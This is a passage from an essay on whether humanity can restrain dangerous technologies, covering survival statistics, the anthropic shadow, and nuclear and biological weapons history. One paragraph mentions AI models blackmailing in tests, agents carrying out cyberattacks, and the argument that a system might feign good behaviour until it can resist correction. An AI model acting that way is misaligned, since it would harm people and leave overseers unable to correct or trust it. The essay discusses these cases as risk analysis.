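If each technology carried a 50% risk, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about one in a million, so we can dismiss a risk that high. But if the risk were 14%, the chance would still be about 5%. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis only if it gives the observed result a chance of less than 5%. By that standard, 20 successes in a row are compatible with any risk up to about 14% per technology.

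| Independent gambles survived | Highest risk per gamble that the record does not rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These are upper limits, and a best guess would be lower. Someone who started out treating every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after 20 successes, put the chance of failure next time at one in 22, or about 4.5%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a similar figure, 5%, for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. If all 20 gambles had carried a 5% risk, humanity would have had a 36% chance of surviving them all, so we can't judge from 20 successes whether the researchers are too worried.

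Real technologies also fit the assumptions badly. Their outcomes are not independent, because the same governments and companies, with the same habits of caution, handled many of them. If one shared factor decided every outcome, such as how well societies recover from shocks, 20 successes would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Some successes may also have been luck, as some nuclear near-misses suggest.

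The gambles differ, too. The telephone could not have killed everyone, so surviving it is no evidence that we would survive a technology that could. If we count only the inventions that could have threatened civilisation, the list may be closer to five than to 20. Later technologies are also more powerful than earlier ones, so surviving the earlier ones does not show that we can handle the later ones.

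A defender of the inductive reading can answer that the record includes the size of past disasters as well as the absence of catastrophe. If very large disasters were likely, we might expect to have seen many fairly large ones. Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation using a threshold of 15% of humanity killed, and notes that the two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share. This is useful evidence about wars and natural epidemics, but weaker evidence about a danger that has no smaller version, or whose smaller versions have a different cause.

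### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. We cannot put a ball back, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

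Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government could try to ban nuclear physics and confiscate all the glass, but students would work out the secret and people would keep some glass, so before long anyone angry enough could destroy a city.

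Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at governing itself. States cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible. They have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

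The urn shows why it is a mistake to measure how good the average invention is. A thousand white balls do not make up for one black one, and a long run of white balls is only weak evidence that no black ones are left. But the same uncertainty counts against Bostrom's remark about luck, because we would see a run without black balls if humanity had been lucky, and also if the urn contained none. Nuclear physics could be an example of luck, or of a general tendency for very destructive things to be hard to make.

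The image also leaves out that one ball can make another less dangerous. Vaccines, for example, reduce the danger of an engineered virus. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a period of vulnerability can end when people develop an affordable defence. People can also sometimes look at a ball before taking it out, which is the purpose of safety research.

Pushing forward has worked so far for humanity as a whole, but not for everyone. Bostrom suggests that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not invented them.

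### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Another objection to the inductive reading is that humanity's survival so far may be no evidence of safety at all. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to notice, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this selection effect makes people underestimate the danger of catastrophes. The term "anthropic shadow" refers to the part of possible history that no survivor could observe.

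Their example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity only a 10% chance of survival. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, eruptions would hit 500, and people would survive on 50 of those and on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 surviving populations, only 50, or about 9%, would find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivors would find one in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

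They use this against a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe. The argument is that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies than colliders produce for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them, so a collider should not destroy them either. They reply that if a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to make the argument.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the effect does not distort estimates of risk. The example with 1,000 planets assumes that we already know how dangerous they are, when that is what we want to find out. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, and 1,000 safer ones, where it is 10%. After ten periods, people will be alive on about three of the dangerous planets and 389 of the safer ones. Someone who is alive after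 ten periods should therefore think their planet is probably one of the safer ones. Survivors do see unusually few eruptions for the type of planet they live on, but their survival is also evidence that the planet is a safer type, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out.

He also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth. Jill could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so for her the Earth's long survival is ordinary evidence that it is fairly safe. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which is not evidence about the danger from volcanoes. So if Jill should conclude that the Earth is fairly safe, Jack should too.

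Toby Crisford made a similar objection before Thomas, in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). In the online discussion that Rose (2024) started about Thomas's paper, commenters looked for assumptions under which the anthropic shadow would still hold. The effect seems to be large only if people take the present date as given, and then consider every world that still has people in it just as probable as it was at the start. This reasoning ignores the evidence of survival, and one commenter doubted that anyone accepts it.

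If Thomas is right, as seems likely, believers in the precedent objection can count humanity's survival as evidence. But this doesn't change the 14% in the earlier calculation, which already counts survival in full, with no correction for the shadow. The record is also still short and consists mostly of things unlike advanced AI.

A long record of survival can show that a risk is low if the danger has stayed the same. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. They say they can give no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear and biological warfare. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only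 81 years, which by the 95% standard is compatible with a yearly risk of civilisation-ending nuclear war of up to about 3.6%. There is no record yet of people living with superintelligence.

### Learning from accidents

Perhaps the best reason to expect the good record to continue is that it came from people noticing and fixing their mistakes, not just from luck. Early refrigeration machines, for example, used ammonia, ether and sulphuric acid, and PBS's *The Conquest of Cold* names their dangers as one reason artificial ice was slow to spread. From around 1930, manufacturers replaced such substances with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and are barely toxic. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase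 out CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. In a reply that Bates published, Juma gives the search for replacements under the Protocol as an example of inclusive innovation, because it brought in companies such as DuPont that stood to lose business.

The repair took more than half a century, and it worked because the damage built up slowly, scientists could measure it, and the ozone layer could recover once people stopped making the chemicals. Bostrom imagines a case in which industry needed such chemicals on a far larger scale and their effects on the climate were severe but delayed. People could then have learned of their mistake too late to correct it.

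Trial and error works well for much of what goes wrong with AI. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, someone can report it and the company can change the model. Developers also release models gradually, each somewhat more capable than the last, so problems may show up while the models are still too weak to do the worst damage. The blackmail in Anthropic's tests and the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents were warnings of this kind, and the cyberattacks helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down.

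Yudkowsky and Soares expect pushing forward to stop working once an AI system is strong enough to defeat the people correcting it. A system that wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, and fixes developed on weaker models might fail on it. An optimist can reply that systems will probably become good at deception gradually, so less skilled ones would try it first and get caught, giving people a warning and something to study. That is plausible, and the incidents so far support it, but it assumes that developers will not train away the clumsy attempts and leave the skilful ones.

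Other dangers fail the test for different reasons. Nobody can take back an engineered virus after releasing it, or a dangerous AI model after publishing its weights. If people gradually lose their influence to AI systems, there may be no single accident to learn from, and by the time they recognise the mistake they may lack the power to fix it.

Trial and error also becomes a poor method quite quickly as accidents get more serious. Suppose that developers need ten serious accidents to learn how to make a technology safe. If one such accident in 10,000 is impossible to recover from, learning this way carries about a 0.1% risk of an unrecoverable accident. At one in 100, the risk is nearly 10%, and at one in ten, it is 65%. Aircraft designers could learn from crashes because no crash could kill more than a tiny fraction of humanity.

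Learning from accidents also takes time. Investigators may need months to understand an accident, and if companies have released two more generations of AI in the meantime, the lesson may no longer apply. To rely on trial and error, a developer has to keep the trials small, stay able to shut a system down, and leave enough time between models to find out what went wrong with the last one, which is much slower than pushing forward as fast as possible.

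## Nuclear weapons: built in haste, then partly limited

Both sides of the argument over AI cite nuclear weapons. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb only six and a half years later, with no apparent restraint. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could have built them. Barnett and colleagues treat the bomb as the real test of whether governments can refuse a weapon that offers an overwhelming advantage. Scientists and governments faced that choice many times and did not always choose the same way.

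### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Leo Szilard patented the idea of such a chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British navy to keep it secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

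In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist, proposing that physicists in Britain, France and the United States publish nothing on the subject if fission did release enough. A month later Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, each found that uranium gives off about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Joliot-Curie's team found the same. According to a history by OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, did not.

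Joliot-Curie refused to wait. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account from 1945, says this was apparently because an American journal had already printed one letter, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. That mistake and his refusal were enough to defeat the voluntary agreement, though most of the people involved wanted it to work, and publication continued freely for about another year.

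A second attempt to restrict publication of fission research succeeded. In April 1940, with much of Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals published. Physicists began to send it their papers on fission and to hold back the dangerous ones. Around the same time, Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which meant that this cheap material could be used to build a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result because his graphite was not pure enough, so the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this slowed Germany, whose project was short of money anyway.

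In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilard's campaign is a precedent for restraint in publishing research, but not in building weapons. He wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, and in 1939 he also drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support American uranium research.

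### Fear of a German bomb

The fear was reasonable. Germany had discovered fission, had excellent physicists and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Their estimate was far too low, but earlier ones had run to tons, and theirs made a bomb seem practical during the war. The Manhattan Project started in 1942, employed around 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

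By then the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and had cut back its support. For most of the race, only the Allies were making a serious effort to build one. They could not know this, and if they had wrongly assumed that Germany was not a threat, they might have lost the war. This is one of the strongest cases for the claim that a country must build a technology before its rival does, yet even here the claim rested on a false belief about the rival.

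### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and at high enough temperatures nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make it fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the world. It would die out if the hot air lost energy, mainly as radiation, faster than fusion supplied it.

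Oppenheimer was worried enough to go to Michigan and consult Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research. Hans Bethe, who would lead the project's theoretical division, was not worried. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes him as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", because he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. According to Physics Today, Bethe estimated that neither the temperature nor the pressure of the first explosion would be high enough for ignition. But nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would fuse, so the physicists had no experimental way to rule it out before they tested the bomb in July 1945.

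A year after the test, Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote a fuller analysis. They assumed very high fusion rates and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, by a factor of about 1.6 even at the most dangerous temperature. No bomb then planned could have heated a large enough volume of air to that temperature. They nevertheless recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental evidence was poor. The report stayed secret until the 1970s.

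Compton later gave the novelist Pearl Buck a more dramatic version, which she published in 1959. He said the physicists would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe's account makes such a limit seem unlikely, and the project never paused while the physicists worked out the answer. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk at that limit meant about 6,900 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who also counted future generations would have wanted a far lower limit.

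The physicists deserve credit for checking, and they were right, but the same kind of calculation could go wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons, or six million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The atmospheric calculation had more room for error, but anyone who cites it as proof that experts can work out such dangers in advance should also consider Castle Bravo.

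### Going on after Germany's defeat

In late 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project from Britain, left around the end of that year. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Rotblat later recalled that many colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

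Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic test. Joy blamed momentum for the decision to continue. Momentum was strong, but the war with Japan was also a reason, and American planners were preparing an invasion they expected to be very bloody. Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project, now tried to stop the bomb from being used. In July he and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan unless the Japanese had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them, but Truman probably never saw the petition.

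The original justification for the bomb disappeared before the bomb was built, but the project did not slow down. Nobody had agreed in advance what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop it. By 1944 the government had also built enormous factories, and ending the project would have meant admitting that it had wasted the money.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors worldwide. Ownership mattered because the same plants could make reactor fuel or bomb material, and an inspector might not notice the switch in time. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape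 it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, banning and destroying the weapons before setting up controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. If the United States disarmed first, the Soviets could build bombs in secret, but opening the Soviet Union first would let the Americans learn where its industry was while they still had the world's only nuclear arsenal. Two American test explosions in the Pacific that July made agreement harder.

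The UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further in the Security Council. Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that stopped him from building a bomb. The plan's failure is good evidence that a country that is behind in a race will be reluctant to freeze it, but weaker evidence about what countries at a similar level would do.

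### The hydrogen bomb and "technically sweet" work

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller and others wanted to respond with a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met in October and unanimously recommended against the programme.

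The committee opposed building the hydrogen bomb even though it thought an intensive effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. It argued that the bomb had no natural limit to its explosive power, that its main use would be to kill civilians, and that America's existing atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack. Six members wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to make the same promise. They pointed out that a test would probably be detectable from outside the Soviet Union, so the agreement would not need inspectors there.

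Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. According to one official's later account, he asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, was told they could, and said the United States had no choice. The Americans tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a bomb of comparable design three years later.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, argued that the United States could still have waited safely, because its large atomic bombs would have deterred an attack while it caught up. Both could be right, since Soviet scientists might have gone ahead whatever the United States did, and an American delay might have done little harm. But nobody tried the agreement Fermi and Rabi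 suggested, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have failed.

Oppenheimer's best-known remark about scientists comes from this dispute. In 1954, at the hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance, he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. He was explaining why he had dropped his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, though people often quote the remark as a general confession that scientists cannot stop themselves. The 1949 design was clumsy and might never have worked, but in early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that clearly would. Oppenheimer said he doubted that the committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known about that design.

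The remark is more troubling given that the committee had made a serious moral argument against the weapon. Good engineering weakened its chairman's support for that argument, although the weapon was no less destructive than before. Scientific opposition may therefore be least reliable when a dangerous project starts to go well.

### How many countries stopped

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them at the time. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and incentive to build them, according to the history website Bunk. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

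The most useful count of the countries that considered it is by Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*.

| Stage | Countries | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Explored a weapons programme | 31 | |
| Launched one | 17 | 55% |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | 59% |
| Still have them | 9 | 90% |

Published summaries of Bleek's paper differ on the number of programmes. The one from Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, gives 17, while another gives 16. Some disagreement is to be expected, because deciding when a committee and a few studies amount to a programme takes judgment. The number of countries that succeeded is much less uncertain.

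Twenty-one of the 31 candidates never got the bomb, but more than half of the candidates that launched a programme succeeded. The countries that held back mostly did so early, before they had built laboratories and given powerful people a reason to continue. The count may understate how many countries held back early, since a government that briefly considered a bomb and dropped the idea would have left few records.

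Some countries stopped because of outside force or pressure, not restraint. War and international inspectors ended Iraq's programme. Taiwan and South Korea had more choice, but they gave up theirs under heavy American pressure. Sweden is a better example of restraint. It spent years on research towards a bomb and had the industry to build one, but abandoned the idea in the 1960s after a public argument over its cost, its morality and whether it would make Sweden safer. South Africa went further and dismantled the six bombs it had already built.

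Giving up nuclear weapons can look unwise later. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and handed them over to Russia. Ukraine received promises that its borders would be respected, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Ukraine did not give up a working deterrent, but other governments will remember that it gave up the weapons and was later invaded.

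Many countries held back from building nuclear weapons because their circumstances differed from those of the first builders. The United States began during a world war, with no treaty to break and no reliable information about its rival. Most later candidates decided in peacetime, and many had a nuclear-armed ally that promised to defend them. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies the countries that faced this decision by how serious a threat they faced, how strong they were compared with their enemies and how much protection they had from allies. This pattern fits Dafoe's view that competition drives adoption, but not the stronger idea that a decisive weapon will spread to everyone who can make it.

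The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also helped. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. A prediction of disaster can fail because people act on it, which may be partly why Kennedy's did. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) makes that argument about the fear that civil reactors would lead to bombs. It calls this at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy" because the fear led governments to watch for secret programmes and threaten sanctions.

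These limits would not have helped if the goal had been to prevent the first bomb. One determined country was enough to build it, and the Soviet Union had its own only four years after the United States.

### Limits on tests and on size

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing moved underground, and most of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in history came after it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Yet countries have mostly obeyed it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out confirmed tests since it opened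 for signature, and the gap since the last one, North Korea's in September 2017, is the longest since 1945.

The number of warheads fell too, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to the regularly updated online report *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Most of this 83% fall came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and both sides had far more weapons than they could use.

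Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that Maas lists among the weapons countries gave up. Teller proposed it in 1954 to the General Advisory Committee, by then chaired by Rabi, who reportedly dismissed it as an advertising stunt. It would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one of 50 megatons in 1961. Countries lost almost nothing by not building it, because ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city, and a weapon that size would have been hard to deliver and would have spread fallout over friends as well as enemies. The case shows that technical ambition does not always lead to a weapon being built, but also that a weapon is much easier to refuse when it gives no advantage.

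### Two near-misses

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute and went through most of its arming steps. In a declassified 1969 memo, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety at the Sandia laboratory, wrote that three of that bomb's four safety devices had failed to work properly and that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. Designers fit several safety devices because some may fail, but they did not intend to depend on the last one.

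The second case is more famous but less certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, said decades later that the exhausted captain thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, until others, including a senior officer named Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Records confirm the charges, the torpedo and the surfacing, but the evidence for the captain's order is Orlov's recollection, which other Soviet officers have doubted.

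Neither event would necessarily have ended civilisation, and one may not have been as close a call as people think. But building the weapons meant depending for decades on switches and tired officers.

### Where the limits stand in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement. The American government wants a new agreement that includes China, but negotiations have not begun.

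The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling weapons they had already retired. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In *World nuclear forces* (2026), SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arms, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

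| Country | Warheads available to the military, early 2026 | Direction, as estimated by Kristensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | Falling slowly |
| China | 620 | Rising |
| France | 290 | Stable |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Rising |
| India | 190 | Rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | Rising |
| Israel | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | Rising |

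The test ban is under strain too. The United States has accused China and Russia of very small secret tests, which they deny. In Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, says nobody has independently confirmed the accusations and that seismic data on an alleged Chinese test in June 2020 are inconclusive. Because the treaty is not in force, no country can demand an inspection to settle the matter. Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". In September, the US agency that maintains the country's warheads set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Better detection would reduce the temptation to test in response to a false accusation.

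Diplomacy has produced little so far. The May conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters found no timetable and no plan for arms-control talks (2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). A more practical step may be the visits to each other's nuclear sites that the United States and China were discussing in October (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*).

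The number of nuclear-armed countries has not grown since North Korea's first test in 2006, but the limits on how many weapons the largest nuclear powers may deploy have lapsed. New START, which set those limits, lasted exactly 15 years. Even when verification works, a treaty like this only delays a buildup, and governments have to want a replacement before it expires.

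## Biological weapons: a ban that one signatory secretly broke

Nuclear treaties limited weapons that their owners still valued, but governments agreed to give up all biological weapons, which use disease to kill or disable. The United States did so in 1969, before there was a treaty to sign, in the decision Joy called a "shining example". The Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed while building the largest biological weapons programme in history.

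### Why Nixon gave up a working weapon

By the late 1960s the American army had a stockpile of biological weapons ready for use. President Richard Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had requested a review, according to the document summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The review lasted six months and involved every relevant agency.

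It concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Disease takes days to act, depends on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own side, so a commander could hardly plan a battle around it. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled that Nixon told him, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," when he asked whether to keep a few germs as a deterrent.

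Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, argued that because biological weapons were cheap, a country that could never afford a nuclear arsenal might build them, particularly if American research had already shown that they worked. He thought a rich nuclear power had little to gain from such weapons and a lot to lose if they spread.

Public opinion mattered too. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, and American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing protests at home and abroad. None of these were biological weapons, but critics attacked chemical and biological warfare together. Giving up biological weapons was an easy way to answer the critics.

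According to Time's *Defense*, Nixon overruled the Pentagon, which had insisted that it needed to match Soviet capabilities. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would do only defensive research. He asked for nothing in return. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

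In the formal order, which the State Department has published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Nixon however kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and Nixon's decision made one much easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins except in types and amounts that peaceful or protective work can justify. They also promise to have no weapons for delivering them, to destroy any they own and not to help anyone else get them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

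The treaty has to allow peaceful work, because nobody can develop a vaccine without handling the disease. But this means that finding a dangerous germ in a laboratory doesn't show whether anyone has broken the treaty. The equipment and methods don't show it either, because the same ones are used for medicines and weapons, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

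The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Fluegel calls the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". American officials accepted it because they had already given up the weapons and did not think a country that cheated would gain much.

### Why the Soviet Union went the other way

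The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, its leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. The treaty did not exist yet, so its lack of inspectors cannot have been the original reason for the programme, but it did allow the Soviet Union to sign the treaty and continue the work.

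Yuri Ovchinnikov, the scientist who did most to bring the programme about, seems to have wanted money for biology. Soviet biologists were far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics until 1964. Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the top leadership, argued that the new methods were vital to national defence. By one account, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal, but several former scientists told him and his co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons.

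General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing Soviet programme, needed a reason to keep it going. Some officials in the defence ministry thought that it achieved little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, almost exactly what Nixon's advisers had concluded about the American programme. A supposed American lead in genetic weapons gave Smirnov a reason to continue.

Many people in Moscow doubted that the Americans had stopped. Reporters watched the US Army destroy its stocks. In August 1972 Soviet officials toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, but the delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew this was false.

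American intelligence had helped to create the suspicion by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s to make the Soviet Union believe in a secret American programme. In their 2012 history, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

Proper inspections in the United States might have reassured officials who had honest doubts, but not those who wanted the programme anyway. It is hard to tell which group mattered more, because the Soviet documents are still secret and most of what historians know comes from scientists who were not senior enough to be told about high-level decisions. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the leadership wanted the weapons or which country it meant to use them against.

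### Seventeen years without proof

The usual figure for the programme's size, about 70,000 people, comes from Ken Alibek, who was deputy director of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that concealed much of the work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives his breakdown: some 40,000 people at Biopreparat (about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers), roughly 15,000 at five military institutes, about 10,000 working on weapons against crops and livestock, and the rest at other institutions. There were 47 sites outside the military. This is one defector's estimate, but the programme would have been very large even with half as many people.

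A secret can last for years even when many people share it. The first defector from the programme reached the West in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. If Alibek's staff figure held throughout, there was one defection in more than a million person-years of work. Most of the staff probably knew only their own small part, and Soviet citizens could not easily leave.

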